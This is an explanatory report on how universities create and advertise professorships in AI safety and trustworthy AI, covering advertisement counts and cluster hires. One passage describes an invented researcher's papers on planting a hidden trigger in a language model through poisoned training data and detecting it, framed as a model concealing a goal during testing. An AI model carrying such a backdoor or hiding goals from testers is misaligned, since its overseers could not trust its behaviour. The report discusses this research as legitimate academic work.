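# Faculty positions designated for AI safety and trustworthy AI

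## How a university creates a professorship and gives it a topic

A designated position in AI safety is a professorship whose title or advertisement names AI safety, alignment, trustworthy AI or a close equivalent. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. Universities have advertised designated positions since about 2022, mostly in computer science and neighbouring departments, and donors, foundations and governments have paid for some of them. Safety researchers can also apply for ordinary computer science posts whose advertisements don't mention safety. How much the label means depends on who added it and at what stage.

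### From request to offer

A faculty line is a budgeted professorship that a department has permission to fill. Lines are scarce, and a department that loses a professor does not always keep the line. At New Mexico State University, for example, the provost (the chief academic officer) can allocate lines from a redistribution pool to departments that ask for them.

The topic is often proposed early, when a dean asks the provost for permission to fill a faculty position. Under the University of Oklahoma's *Request for Regular Faculty Searches* (2023), the dean must say whether somebody has left, whether the new professor will work in the same area or meet a need elsewhere, and which field and subfield the department has in mind. A department that wants a professor of AI safety must therefore argue for that position over other uses of the same money. Under Duke University's *Solicitation for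 Search Plans*, deans collect plans from departments, combine and rank them, and send one plan per school to the provost, who authorises the searches.

A search is the process of advertising the position, interviewing candidates and making an offer. A committee of professors writes the advertisement. Miami University's *Hiring Procedures for Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty* require the equal opportunity office and the academic personnel office to review the text, and they require the department to separate required qualifications from desired ones. The committee later scores applicants against both lists and marks anyone who lacks a required qualification as "Not Qualified". Before it sees any applications, the department therefore has to decide whether to make AI safety a requirement, which would disqualify applicants without it, or only a preference.

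The American faculty hiring calendar runs from late summer to spring. Under William & Mary's *Tenure Eligible & Teaching Faculty Search Matrix 2026-27*, the dean's office authorises searches in early August and departments start advertising in mid-September. Committees begin reading applications 30 to 45 days after the posting appears and finish remote interviews by the end of November. Campus visits take place between mid-January and 26 February, and the department must request permission by 7 March to make an offer.

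Computer science has a looser hiring schedule. Liu, who began looking at American computer science posts in autumn 2022, puts applications between October and January, campus interviews between January and April, and offers between February and May. A former department chair at Georgia Tech, writing in *Offer Timing* (2024), describes a season that runs from January to June or later, because candidates hold one offer for months while they wait for a better one. He preferred to start making offers in early April, except when the position "might disappear for financial or other reasons". Grimson (2008), in *Faculty Recruitment Timelines*, warned that some positions go unfilled because the process runs so late. An advertisement alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone was hired.

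Any one applicant is unlikely to be hired. The University of Michigan's computer science division received 591 faculty applications in 2023–24, 562 of them for tenure-track posts, and invited 38 people to interview, according to figures reproduced on the *Miscellaneous* page of an online guide for computer scientists. At Miami University, a committee typically brings three or four people to campus for each opening. The department then recommends a candidate, but only the president and the provost can appoint.

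### Types of post, and who pays

Most of the posts discussed below are tenure-track, meaning that a review, usually in the sixth year, leads to either a permanent post (tenure) or dismissal. The usual entry rank is assistant professor, and associate and full professors in the United States generally have tenure. New assistant professors in computing are further into their careers than they used to be. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of those hired in 2024 had completed a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate), up from 15% in 2018.

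| Type of post | Who pays the salary | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track professorship | The university, from its regular budget | Until the review; then permanently, or not at all |
| Tenured professorship | The university, from its regular budget | Until the professor retires or leaves |
| Endowed chair | The yearly payout of an invested gift, sometimes with university money on top | Indefinitely for the chair, though its holder can change |
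| Joint appointment | Two departments, or a university and an outside employer, in agreed shares | As long as the underlying post or agreement lasts |
| Term-limited post | Usually a grant, a foundation, a government programme or a donor | Until a set date, unless somebody renews the money |

The university usually provides a start-up package that pays for students and equipment in a new professor's first years. An endowed chair can be a new position, or a title and funding that the university gives to a professor it already employs, so a donation does not always add a professor.

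Joint appointments seem natural for AI safety, which borders on philosophy, law and public policy. Amato and colleagues note that a joint appointment can widen a researcher's influence but take time from the work that counts towards promotion. They add that tenure often requires national or international prominence in one discipline, which interdisciplinary researchers may lack because their reputation is spread over several.

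Universities can fill lines through open searches and cluster hires, which mostly produce ordinary professorships on the regular budget. An open search accepts candidates from all areas of computer science. In a cluster hire, the university approves and advertises a set of lines on one theme together, usually in more than one department, and a donor may pay for part of it. One advertisement can mix several approaches. In a notice for 2025–26 on the job board of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Johns Hopkins University's computer science department announced separate tracks for machine learning systems, AI policy and AI for science, a general track for the rest of AI and data science, and support for a cross-departmental cluster on the foundations of machine learning. The department expected to make several offers, at all ranks, but the notice didn't show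 how many lines each track had.

### What the labels mean

Five labels recur in these advertisements, and researchers do not agree on where one stops and the next begins.

*Alignment* is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines it similarly, as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

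*AI security* is the protection of AI systems against attackers, and of other systems against attackers who use AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues for a clear distinction based on intent, with unintended harm belonging to safety and deliberate attack to security. Its example is a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum catches accidental corruption, but an adversary who alters the message can also recompute the checksum, so detecting the change requires cryptography. The distinction is useful, but many people ignore it. The paper notes that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted malicious use under safety. The broad definition of AI safety at the start of this section does the same, so work on misuse falls under both labels.

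*Trustworthy AI* is an umbrella term for robustness, privacy, fairness, explainability, security and often safety. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) reproduces a list of eight characteristics based on a framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The list includes "safe" alongside privacy, fairness and accountability. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that work as intended, withstand disturbance and operate securely. It places fairness and transparency under responsible AI, and value alignment and the prevention of misuse under safe AI, so alignment research falls outside its definition of trustworthy AI.

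*Responsible AI*, the loosest of the five terms, usually stresses fairness, accountability and transparency in how people build and use a system. The literature review *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that authors often use it interchangeably with "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) treats all such terms as brand names, often poorly defined and sometimes confused, for principles that largely repeat one another. That seems about right. Safety specialists Casper and Mindermann blur the terms further by describing technical AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

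An invented candidate shows what this does to a job application. Suppose she has four papers on language models:

- an attack, in which somebody slips documents into the training data and so plants a trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour
- a detector that finds such a trigger from the model's internal activity, before anyone has typed the phrase
- an experiment on whether ordinary safety training removes the trigger (mostly it does not)
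- a trial of the detector on a model that summarises hospital records

For a post in alignment, she leads with the safety-training experiment. She presents the planted trigger as a stand-in for a goal that a model might conceal during testing, and the detector as a way to find that goal. For a post in AI security, she leads with the attack and presents the rest of her work as a defence against it. For a post in trustworthy AI, she leads with the hospital trial, and her research statement covers robustness and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's inner workings).

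All three versions of her application are honest. They differ in the order of the papers, the opening page of the research statement and perhaps one referee. Amato and colleagues recommend about three referees for a hiring decision. The interview questions will differ more than the applications. A security professor will want to know what the attacker can see and change, while an alignment researcher will doubt that a planted trigger resembles anything a model would develop by itself. If the committee for trustworthy AI wants someone who studies discrimination in lending, her work won't fit the position however she presents it.

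### In the title or in the list

A university can name a topic in a professorship's title or in a list of areas of interest. Naming it in the title is the stronger designation because the topic then defines the post. The University of Georgia's computer science department has advertised an "Assistant Professor with an Emphasis on AI Security" beside a separate post in system security, and the full title of Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* listing includes "Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models". A topic in a list is one of several that the department would like to see. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* notice lists five areas of interest, starting with "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", after the words "include, but are not limited to".

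Georgia's posting is much stronger evidence than Binghamton's. Georgia could not easily give its AI security post to a database researcher, however good, without departing from its published text. Binghamton could hire a specialist in online harassment, or somebody from none of the five areas, and still have done what it announced. Including a topic in a list invites applications from safety researchers without committing the department to hire one. Binghamton's entry also spells out the topic as adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection and robust or secure systems. Our invented candidate would fit that description because of her attack paper, but a colleague who works on whether future systems will accept correction from their operators probably would not.

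Some advertisements fall between the two. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) has a general title, but the university sought expertise in AI-driven cybersecurity or cyber operations, or in trustworthiness. A count based on titles alone would miss this advertisement, although its text narrows the field of candidates much more than Binghamton's does.

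Even a topic in a professorship's title shows only what the university advertised, not what somebody funded or whom the university appointed. A department can advertise a post in AI safety and fail to fill it, and a donor can endow a chair that goes, without any advertisement, to a professor already on the staff. Yearly counts of advertisements therefore measure only what departments said they wanted.

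An open search does not limit candidates to one topic. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Computer Science Faculty Hiring* page announces two posts for the 2026–27 recruitment year and invites "outstanding candidates in all areas of Computer Science". According to Oxford's job notice, *Two Associate Professorships or Professorships of Computer Science (with Tutorial Fellowships)* (2026), each post belongs jointly to the department and a college, either Wadham or Christ Church, with a combined salary of £57,986 to £77,366. Oxford appoints even people straight from a doctorate as associate professors, and the post becomes permanent after a successful review during the first five years. Applications close on 16 December 2026. Shortlisted candidates give research talks and teaching presentations online in February, the colleges interview in mid-March, and the posts start on 1 September 2027.

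Nothing in either text mentions safety, and the department's two previous rounds, three posts for 2024–25 and seven for 2025–26, were open to all areas as well. If one of the two new posts goes to an alignment researcher, a count of designated advertisements will record nothing. Yet such an appointment would arguably say more about the standing of safety research than a designated hire, since the panel would have preferred that person to cryptographers and database researchers with no place set aside. (Departments can have unwritten preferences in open searches too, so the inference is not airtight.)

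The same department does use the AI safety label for a more junior post. In August 2026 it advertised a job titled *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026), in a machine learning group led by Yarin Gal, at £35,681 to £39,424 a year. The job ends on 1 October 2027, one month after the two new professors start, but it may be extended, subject to a project review and further project funding.

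## How many advertised positions name safety or trustworthy AI

There seems to be no published count of professorships designated for AI safety. The closest substitute is a survey by Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who has tallied advertisements for computer science faculty by research topic since the hiring round for 2015. His figures are good evidence of how many positions departments advertise and how much of that demand is for AI, but weak evidence of the demand for safety, mainly because of how he labels topics.

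### How Wills counts advertisements

*Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covers positions starting in 2024. Wills used advertisements from the job sites of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments, and the Association for Computing Machinery, as well as from the Chronicle of Higher Education's Vitae site and HigherEdJobs. He added notices from the mailing list of SIGCSE, a group for computer science educators, because colleges that focus on undergraduates often advertise there. The advertisements appeared between August and mid-November 2023, the same part of the year as in his earlier studies.

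He counted only tenured and tenure-track positions, which excluded teaching professors, lecturers and researchers. The positions also had to be in departments that contain computer science or a closely related programme, at institutions that award at least a bachelor's degree. He noted 33 searches for deans and department chairs but did not count them, since they do not indicate research areas. He also noted but did not count searches in electrical engineering, information science, health and business, and in newer departments of data science or cybersecurity.

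These rules suit ordinary computer science hiring better than hiring in AI safety. A post in a philosophy department or a school of public policy doesn't qualify, even if its title is "AI safety". Oxford's research assistant job on AI safety wouldn't qualify either, because it is a research post. The count also misses a position if a donor signs an agreement in December and the university advertises in February. Of the 423 institutions in the 2024 data, 396 were in the United States.

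In the 2024 data, 340 institutions stated how many people they wanted to hire, and the other 83 wrote something like "multiple positions" or "several positions". Wills counts each of those 83 as four positions if the department is in the top 100 of the U.S. News ranking of graduate schools, and as three otherwise. These values come from his follow-up surveys. In *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022*, for example, departments that had advertised multiple positions reported seeking a median of three, and top-100 departments a median of four.

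That assumption accounts for 291 of the 879 positions, a third of the total, which were estimated rather than taken from advertised numbers. Forty-two of the 83 institutions were in the top-100 group and contributed 168 of these positions, and the other 41 contributed 123. The total would be 754 if all 83 institutions had wanted two people each, and 920 if they had all wanted four.

Wills also gives two totals, 865 positions in his abstract and his summary for the CRA, and 879 in the body of the report. The difference is small, and he doesn't explain it. 879 looks like the safer figure because his breakdowns by type of institution and by highest degree both add up to it.

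Wills next lists the topics that each department asked for. Of the 423 institutions, 311 named at least one topic. These advertised 640 of the 879 positions and mentioned topics 1,508 times in total. Wills then measures each topic in two ways. The mention count gives a topic one mention for each advertisement that lists it, however many positions the advertisement offers. The position count divides each advertisement's positions equally among the topics it lists.

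Suppose a department advertises two positions and lists eight topics, one of them AI safety. AI safety then counts as one mention and as 0.25 of a position (two divided by eight). If a department advertises one position and lists only AI safety, that also counts as one mention, but as a full position.

Some real advertisements list more areas. One from Wentworth Institute of Technology names 13 areas of expertise, from machine learning and cloud computing to AI for gaming, and "responsible/ethical AI" is eleventh. Under Wills's rule, responsible AI would count as one thirteenth of each position, or about 0.08.

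The number of positions that name safety therefore depends heavily on the counting rule. The table applies three rules to three invented advertisements modelled on the cases above.

| Advertisement | Posts with safety in the title | Posts whose text names safety | Positions credited to safety under Wills's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post in AI safety, no other topic | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two posts, eight topics including safety | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
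| One post, 13 topics including safety | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 1.33 |

Wills wants to know which topics departments devote scarce positions to, and splitting each position among the topics in its ad makes sense for that purpose. But a low score for a topic could come from a few posts dedicated to it or from dozens of ads that list it among many others, and that difference matters to someone deciding where to apply.

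### Fewer positions, and a larger share for AI

Advertised faculty hiring in computer science grew for years and has since fallen a long way. Wills found 223 institutions advertising for 2015, when big data, security and systems were the leading areas. He found 267 for 2016 and 394 for 2020. The pandemic interrupted the rise. Wills counted 400 institutions for 2022, which he described as 70% more than the year before, implying only about 235 for 2021. Hiring peaked in the round for 2023, when Wills (2022) analysed advertisements from 437 institutions, 9% more than a year earlier and the highest number in the series up to then.

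| Posts starting in | Institutions | Positions | Share for AI | AI positions implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | "hundreds" | | |
| 2023 | 437 | close to 1,000 | 18% | about 180 |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% | about 185 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | about 171 |

"AI" here means Wills's cluster of artificial intelligence, data mining and machine learning. The last column comes from multiplication and depends on an assumption about advertisements that name no topic.

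The 2026 figures come second-hand from a weak source, *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article by an in-house author at the job board Academic Jobs. The article attributes the numbers only to "a comprehensive review". It describes nearly half of the positions as AI-related, apparently by adding the 21% for security to the 29% for AI, although a security post, such as one in cryptography, need not involve AI. A second Academic Jobs article repeats the percentages as shares of "hires", when they are shares of advertised positions.

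Still, the numbers look like Wills's. The 29% refers to the same cluster of AI, data mining and machine learning, and the article's reported fall of 33% since 2024 matches a drop from 879 to 588 (a drop from 865 would be 32%). The comparison skips a year, so it doesn't show whether the fall happened in one season or over two. The period includes the hiring freezes of 2025.

Some of the decline had started earlier, among top-100 departments, which sought 328 positions for 2024, down from 399 for 2023. The average across American PhD-granting institutions fell from 3.6 positions to 3.1. The size of the drop is uncertain because it depends on the multiplier. The share of top-100 departments advertising an unspecified number of positions fell from 61% for 2023 to 47% for 2024, and some departments may have wanted just as many people but stated a number for 2024.

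CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* of computing departments, which counts faculty in post rather than advertisements, also shows a decline. The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. CRA calculated these trends from departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, so the fall doesn't reflect a change in which departments responded. Meanwhile, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 16.1%. The number of newly admitted doctoral students fell by 15%, which may ease competition for faculty posts later in the decade.

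Academic Jobs wrote that AI and technology posts "bucked the trend". AI's share of computer science positions rose from 21% to 29%, but the number of AI positions probably fell, from about 185 (21% of 879) to about 171 (29% of 588). Rounding can't explain the drop, since even 20.5% of 879 (180) is more than 29.5% of 588 (173). Security fell from roughly 158 positions to 123, although its share rose from 18% to 21%. Everything else in computer science fell from about 536 positions to 294, a loss of 45%. AI's larger share seems to come mostly from that loss, and hardly at all from new AI posts.

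Wills describes the AI share as a share of all positions, but he can calculate it only from the positions with a stated topic, which numbered 640 in 2024. Applied to those, 21% gives about 134 AI positions. The figure of 185 assumes that departments without a stated preference would spread their 239 positions across areas in the same proportions as other departments.

Academic Jobs doesn't report how many of the 588 positions in 2026 named a topic. If the fraction was the same as in 2024, 73%, departments explicitly asked for AI in about 124 positions, again fewer than in 2024. To match the 2024 number, departments would have had to name topics for about 79% of positions. That is possible, because the figure was already 81% in 2024 among PhD-granting departments outside the American top 100, and a department with one position to fill may well be choosier than a department with four. So the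 number of AI positions might have held steady or even risen slightly, but the data don't support a surge.

In 2024, AI was the area most in demand at PhD-granting universities, where professors can train doctoral students in safety research. At private PhD-granting universities in the United States, it accounted for over 30% of positions. Those universities advertised 156 positions, 79% of them with topics, so that share is at least 37 posts even if it covers only positions with topics. Departments whose highest degree is a bachelor's or master's wanted security more than any other area.

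### No label for safety

Wills sorts the topics into 16 areas. In the 2024 edition, the AI area had 13 topics, most of them technical, such as deep learning, reinforcement learning, natural language processing and large language models. Three come close to safety: "Responsible AI", "Explainable AI" and a combined label for AI ethics, fairness and explainability. None of the 16 areas includes AI safety, alignment or trustworthy AI as a topic.

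Rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. The same list has entries for the metaverse, mainframe computing, computational photography and generative art, and few departments were probably seeking a professor of generative art.

Perhaps no department in the sample used the words "AI safety", "alignment" or "trustworthy AI" in the autumn of 2023, or perhaps some did and Wills filed their advertisements under another label. His labels often seem to follow the wording of the advertisements closely. For example, "Explainable AI" has its own entry although a neighbouring label already includes explainability. This suggests that the words were absent, or nearly so. But Wills also merges topics, as in his combined label for ethics, fairness and explainability, and he could easily have put an advertisement for trustworthy AI under "Responsible AI", because many people treat the two as synonyms.

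An advertisement that spells out what it means by trustworthy AI may be split across several areas. Wills places privacy and trusted computing under security, formal methods and verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) under theory, and ethics and social implications under a residual category for other computer science. A department that asks for "trustworthy AI, including fairness, privacy and verification" might therefore add a fraction of a position to each of three areas, and readers could not identify that position from the published totals. A post in AI security like the University of Georgia's would presumably count fully towards security, alongside cryptography and digital forensics.

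The totals give a rough upper limit for the three labels close to safety. All 13 AI topics together received 21% of the 1,508 mentions, or about 317. Artificial intelligence and machine learning were among the four most frequently mentioned topics in computer science, so they presumably accounted for a large part of the 317. The remainder included deep learning, language models, data mining and other topics as well as the three labels. Advertisements that used these three labels were therefore a small minority of those that mentioned AI.

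Small topics are also hard to follow in this series. Wills charts a topic individually only if it reaches 1% of mentions or positions, which in 2024 meant about 15 mentions or six positions. A new speciality could grow from two mentions to ten and still not appear in the chart.

The 2024 labels reflect advertisements that departments wrote around the summer of 2023, and much may have changed since. The list already included generative AI and large language models, so newly popular terms can be added to it. But the 2026 figures in the Academic Jobs article cover only whole areas, so they don't show whether AI safety now has a label.

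### Subject tags as a second count

AcademicJobsOnline, a website where universities post openings and collect applications, provides a rougher check. Listings have subject tags, and the site shows the number of current listings under each tag. On 9 January 2026, its *Job Listings* page for computer science had one listing under "Trustworthy AI", compared with ten under "Artificial Intelligence", five under "Machine Learning", three under "Cybersecurity" and three under "gaming". No tag mentioned AI safety or alignment.

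By 16 August 2026 the "Trustworthy AI" tag had disappeared from the AcademicJobsOnline list. The last tag was then "Trusted execution environments", a hardware security topic, with one listing. Most departments advertise after August, so the "Trustworthy AI" tag probably disappeared only because the one search under it had closed.

The previous season looked similar. In April 2025, AcademicJobsOnline had 14 listings under "Artificial Intelligence", 19 under "All areas", and no tag beginning with "AI safety" or "alignment". Another AcademicJobsOnline list, containing advertisements with December 2024 deadlines, also had 14 listings for AI, and 28 for all areas.

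The tags are inconsistent, seemingly because departments write their own. The January list has separate entries for "Artificial Intelligence", "Artificial intelligence and machine learning", "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" and two more variants. Another tag is a sentence fragment that ranges from cybersecurity through the Internet of Things to software engineering. A safety position could be listed under any of these if the department chose a general tag. The counts also overlap because one listing can have several tags.

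The tags also don't separate professorships from other jobs. AcademicJobsOnline showed nine openings under the AI tag on 23 March 2026. One was from MIT's business school, and another, from Boston University, had a code that suggests an online lectureship. The total also included an assistant professorship that the University of Oregon had withdrawn. Wills would have excluded at least some of these.

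In January 2026, 14 listings were tagged "All areas" and only one was tagged for trustworthy AI. A safety researcher who applied only to listings with a matching tag would have missed the 14 that were open to her on the same terms as to everyone else in computer science.

### What the numbers allow, and a count that would settle it

Advertisements from Stony Brook, Georgia, Binghamton and Arizona show that some designated positions exist, though they do not all come from one season and not all of them would pass Wills's filter. If every AI and security position in the 2026 data had named safety, the total would have been about 294, and the actual number is almost certainly far lower.

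A crude guess in between is possible. In January 2026, the five AcademicJobsOnline tags that spell out "artificial intelligence" as a general field, alone or with machine learning, had 21 listings in total, compared with one for trustworthy AI. Applying that ratio, about 5%, to the 171 AI positions implied for 2026 gives eight. This estimate mixes two ways of counting and depends on a single listing. If the site had carried no trustworthy AI listings that day, the estimate would be zero, and if it had carried three, the estimate would be 24. The result is therefore only good to an order of magnitude. In computer science departments, mostly American, somewhere between a few and a few dozen positions in the 2026 round probably named safety or trustworthy AI, most of them in a list rather than in the title.

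A researcher could replace that guess with a proper count fairly easily by searching the full text of the advertisements, which Wills has already read for the computer science departments in his sample. The search terms would be "AI safety", "alignment", "trustworthy", "responsible AI" and "AI security". The researcher would need to read each match, because "alignment" also appears in sentences about a candidate's fit with the university's mission, and record how many positions the department offered, how many topics it listed, and whether the safety term appeared in the title or the list. Those details would be enough to publish all three kinds of total shown in the earlier table of invented advertisements, so that readers could choose the counting rule that fits their question.

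For AI safety in particular, the search should extend beyond computer science to philosophy, law, public policy and information schools. It should also run through the spring, since posts that depend on a gift or grant may not follow the autumn calendar. The results should list the five terms separately, because a combined total would not show whether 20 new posts were in AI security or in alignment, and those posts would go to different people.

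## Cluster hires and how universities organise them

Universities advertise some designated positions in groups, through cluster hires. The University of Wisconsin–Madison pioneered the practice and hired nearly 150 people in 48 clusters from 1998 onwards, according to a report summarised in The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Faculty Cluster Hiring for Diversity and Institutional Climate*. *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities* (Bloom, Curran and Brint, 2020) counted at least 84 American universities that had tried it, typically with three to eight people per cluster.

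Clusters can bring AI safety into departments that would otherwise have little reason to ask for it. Old Dominion University in Virginia, for example, has advertised a professorship of trustworthy AI for a criminologist. But a cluster's theme has to suit several departments, which tends to weaken its connection to safety.

### From theme to appointment

A cluster starts with money that a president or provost controls and a decision about who may propose themes. In 2014–15, the University of California, Riverside invited all its faculty to propose clusters and, by its own account, received 128 proposals. A committee scored each on ten criteria, including research excellence, diversity and the prospect of federal funding. The leadership then agreed to fund 139 hires in 34 clusters.

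Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) chose four themes for its *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* before asking departments for proposals. A department in Arts & Sciences that wants one of the new positions must submit a form by 15 October 2026 explaining how its search fits one of the themes. The dean's advisory council reviews the competing proposals, and those it endorses go on to a second review at the provost's level, where they presumably compete with proposals from five other schools.

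The university next has to choose a home department for each new professor. Riverside often left this open when it advertised. A lead college ran each search, and the search committee had to plan how faculty from every possible home department would take part, so that each finalist would be someone a department wanted. Old Dominion instead names the home department in each advertisement, which simplifies the search but gives that department more control over who counts as a fit.

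Two groups judge the candidate. The cluster wants someone who will contribute to the theme, and the department wants a colleague who can teach its courses and earn tenure by its standards. Under the University of Utah's *One-U RAI Cluster Hires Program*, for example, the Responsible AI Initiative pays the salary, and the initiative, the office of the senior vice president for academic affairs and the home department each pay a third of the start-up package. But the professor holds tenure, or a place on the tenure track, only in the academic department, while the institute that houses the initiative offers input in reviews. A researcher could therefore satisfy the initiative and still lose her job because her department wanted different publications.

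Johns Hopkins University requires its Bloomberg Distinguished Professors, senior scholars whose chairs are funded by gifts from Michael Bloomberg, to hold tenured positions in at least two schools or divisions. This gives each school or division a stake in the appointment, but each must also agree to it.

### Why the themes are broad

A narrow theme leaves most departments without a candidate. "Interpretability of language models" would suit computer science and perhaps statistics, while "trustworthy AI" can include a cryptographer, a network engineer and a criminologist, so all three of their departments can support the proposal. A broad theme also attracts more applicants, which matters when a committee needs someone a particular department will accept.

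Some administrators care little whether the people they hire work together. One at a large public university told Bloom and colleagues that the main aim was to add people in fields that federal research policy favoured. Only two of the universities in their interviews made close, continuing collaboration an explicit goal.

Bloom and colleagues received survey responses from 199 people hired into clusters at 20 universities. Sixty per cent said their cluster had no agreed research agenda, 62% spent less than a tenth of their research time collaborating within it, and 23% did not collaborate with its members at all. The researchers also examined ten clusters with at least four respondents each. One was fairly cohesive, six seemed to benefit mainly one or two members, and three had never really formed as groups.

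These figures come from universities whose provosts agreed to take part, and 39% of the people contacted replied. The survey also predates the AI clusters described below, though it did include clusters in big data and security. It is still the best available evidence on what working in a cluster is like, and its findings aren't all discouraging, since 56% agreed that their careers had improved after they joined. A safety researcher who takes a cluster post will probably have an ordinary job in a department and a few colleagues elsewhere on campus hired into the same cluster, with no guarantee of real collaboration.

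Breadth has another drawback for AI safety in particular, because a university can follow its plan and fill every position in a trustworthy AI cluster without hiring anyone who works on alignment.

### Where the arrangement breaks

The best-documented failure of cluster hiring is Riverside's. Its first season, 2015–16, produced 44 hires, whom departments described as strong and more diverse than those of recent years, but the same departments felt undermined. In a survey by the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, 82% of respondents said their departments already had strategic hiring plans, and 72% disagreed that the criteria for choosing clusters were clear, according to Higher Ed Dive. Nearly half of the faculty responded, which is high for such a survey, though unhappy faculty may have been more likely to reply.

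Incentives were part of the problem, because departments that were supposed to cooperate on a cluster were also competing to be the home of the person it hired. The professors who chaired searches did extra work for appointments that often went to another department. Inside Higher Ed describes the same resentment more generally among department heads and deans who have to share resources they expected to own.

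An administrator can authorise a search, but departments rarely need a formal veto to influence the hire, because their members have to find the new professor an office, assign courses and eventually vote on tenure. From its second hiring season, Riverside therefore approved campus interviews only after checking that the search chair was consulting the possible home departments and that those departments had found space.

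The provost left midway through that season, which ended with 27 more hires. An interim provost then approved only 11 searches for 2017–18, and in May 2018 the university moved the remaining cluster money into its general central funds. The university had filled 71 of the 139 planned positions, or 51%, in the first two seasons.

Tenure rules can undermine a cluster even where departments cooperate. One respondent told Bloom and colleagues that nobody in a cluster on advanced materials wanted to do joint research, because each member had to meet a different department's requirements to survive. The paper also cites mixed results from Stanford University, where some evidence suggests that people hired into interdisciplinary teams gained tenure less often than those departments hired in the usual way.

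A cluster that hires over several years also depends on budgets not yet approved. One of the universities in the interviews had to return $120 million to its state just before a third round of hiring. When the University of California ordered a hiring freeze in March 2025, Riverside sorted its searches by stage. *Campus response to systemwide hiring freeze* (Jeske, Najera and Watkins, 2025) made a separate group of searches in which candidates had at least been chosen for interview. Money can also cause disputes after the appointment. In *Revised funding policy for faculty separations and transfers between colleges and schools*, Watkins (2021) had to revise the rules on funding when a professor on a centrally funded line leaves the university or moves to another college.

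### Old Dominion's Trustworthy AI cluster

Old Dominion is a public research university in Norfolk, Virginia, with more than 23,000 students. Its provost, Brian Payne, organised what he calls the Centennial Cluster Initiative around the university's 100th anniversary in 2030. He invited department chairs to propose clusters based on the university's research strengths. In the first year the university chose six, all related to AI, with a goal of up to 25 hires. According to Kelsey Kendall's announcement for the university, the six are trustworthy AI, accelerator science, medical simulation, connected systems for health, special education and shipbuilding.

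Twenty-five positions across six clusters would average about four each, though the clusters vary in size. Old Dominion University's *Data Science Faculty of Data-Driven AI in Special Education (Tenure Track/Tenured, F1051A)* is one of two positions in its cluster. The trustworthy AI cluster has advertised at least four.

| Home department | Rank | Advertised start |
|---|---|---|
| School of Cybersecurity | Associate or full professor, to lead the cluster | Fall 2025, then 25 July 2026 |
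| Computer Science | Assistant professor | Fall 2025 |
| Sociology and Criminal Justice | Assistant or associate professor | Fall 2025 |
| Electrical and Computer Engineering, jointly with Cybersecurity | Assistant or associate professor | Fall 2026 |

Only the leader's post is restricted to senior ranks. The university first advertised it on 11 November 2024, in *Associate or Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity (Tenure Track/Tenured)* (2024). The university wanted a strong research record in trustworthy AI, "broadly defined", with a specific interest in the security, safety and privacy of AI systems. The person hired would set up and lead research across the School of Cybersecurity and the other two original departments.

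Those departments each set their own requirements for jobs with the shared label "Trustworthy AI". For *Assistant Professor of Trustworthy AI in Computer Science (Tenure Track)*, the department asked for a doctorate in computer science or a related discipline and a strong record in work that combines AI and cybersecurity. The post in Sociology and Criminal Justice, *Assistant/ Associate Professor of Trustworthy AI (Tenure Track/Tenured, F0641A1)*, requires a doctorate in criminology, criminal justice or sociology, and its holder will teach the department's existing courses. The invented candidate with the planted trigger phrase would have a good chance at the computer science job but would not be eligible for the criminology job.

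The search for a leader continued into a second year. Old Dominion University advertised the post again on 30 September 2025, and *Associate or Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity (Tenure Track/Tenured, F0853A)* gives the new starting date of 25 July 2026. Old Dominion University (2025) posted a further notice on 10 December, with a deadline of 15 January 2026. Daniel Takabi, who chairs the cluster's hiring, answered questions about it. The first search most likely ended without an appointment. But the university has also advertised the same job under another position number, in *Associate or Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity (Tenure Track/Tenured, F1083A)*, so it may have had two senior positions to fill.

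If the leader's post did stay empty, anyone hired for fall 2025 joined a cluster that had no recruited leader. The survey by Bloom and colleagues suggests that this may matter less than it seems. After the researchers accounted for other features, having a recognised leader made no significant difference to members' satisfaction with the environment for collaboration, whereas having a shared agenda and someone who could translate between disciplines did. However, Old Dominion seems to have expected its leader to supply the agenda, and a cluster that combines criminology with network engineering could benefit from a translator.

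Old Dominion University's provost nevertheless wrote in a letter to colleagues that the Trustworthy AI cluster would expand in 2025–26 to include secure AI for healthcare. A fourth department, Electrical and Computer Engineering, joined in the same round. Its post, *Assistant/Associate Professor of Trustworthy AI (Tenure-Track, F0144A)*, is a joint appointment with Cybersecurity, and the work described is mostly network security. All four job descriptions now mention cybersecurity or cybercrime, so "trustworthy AI" at Old Dominion mainly means AI security.

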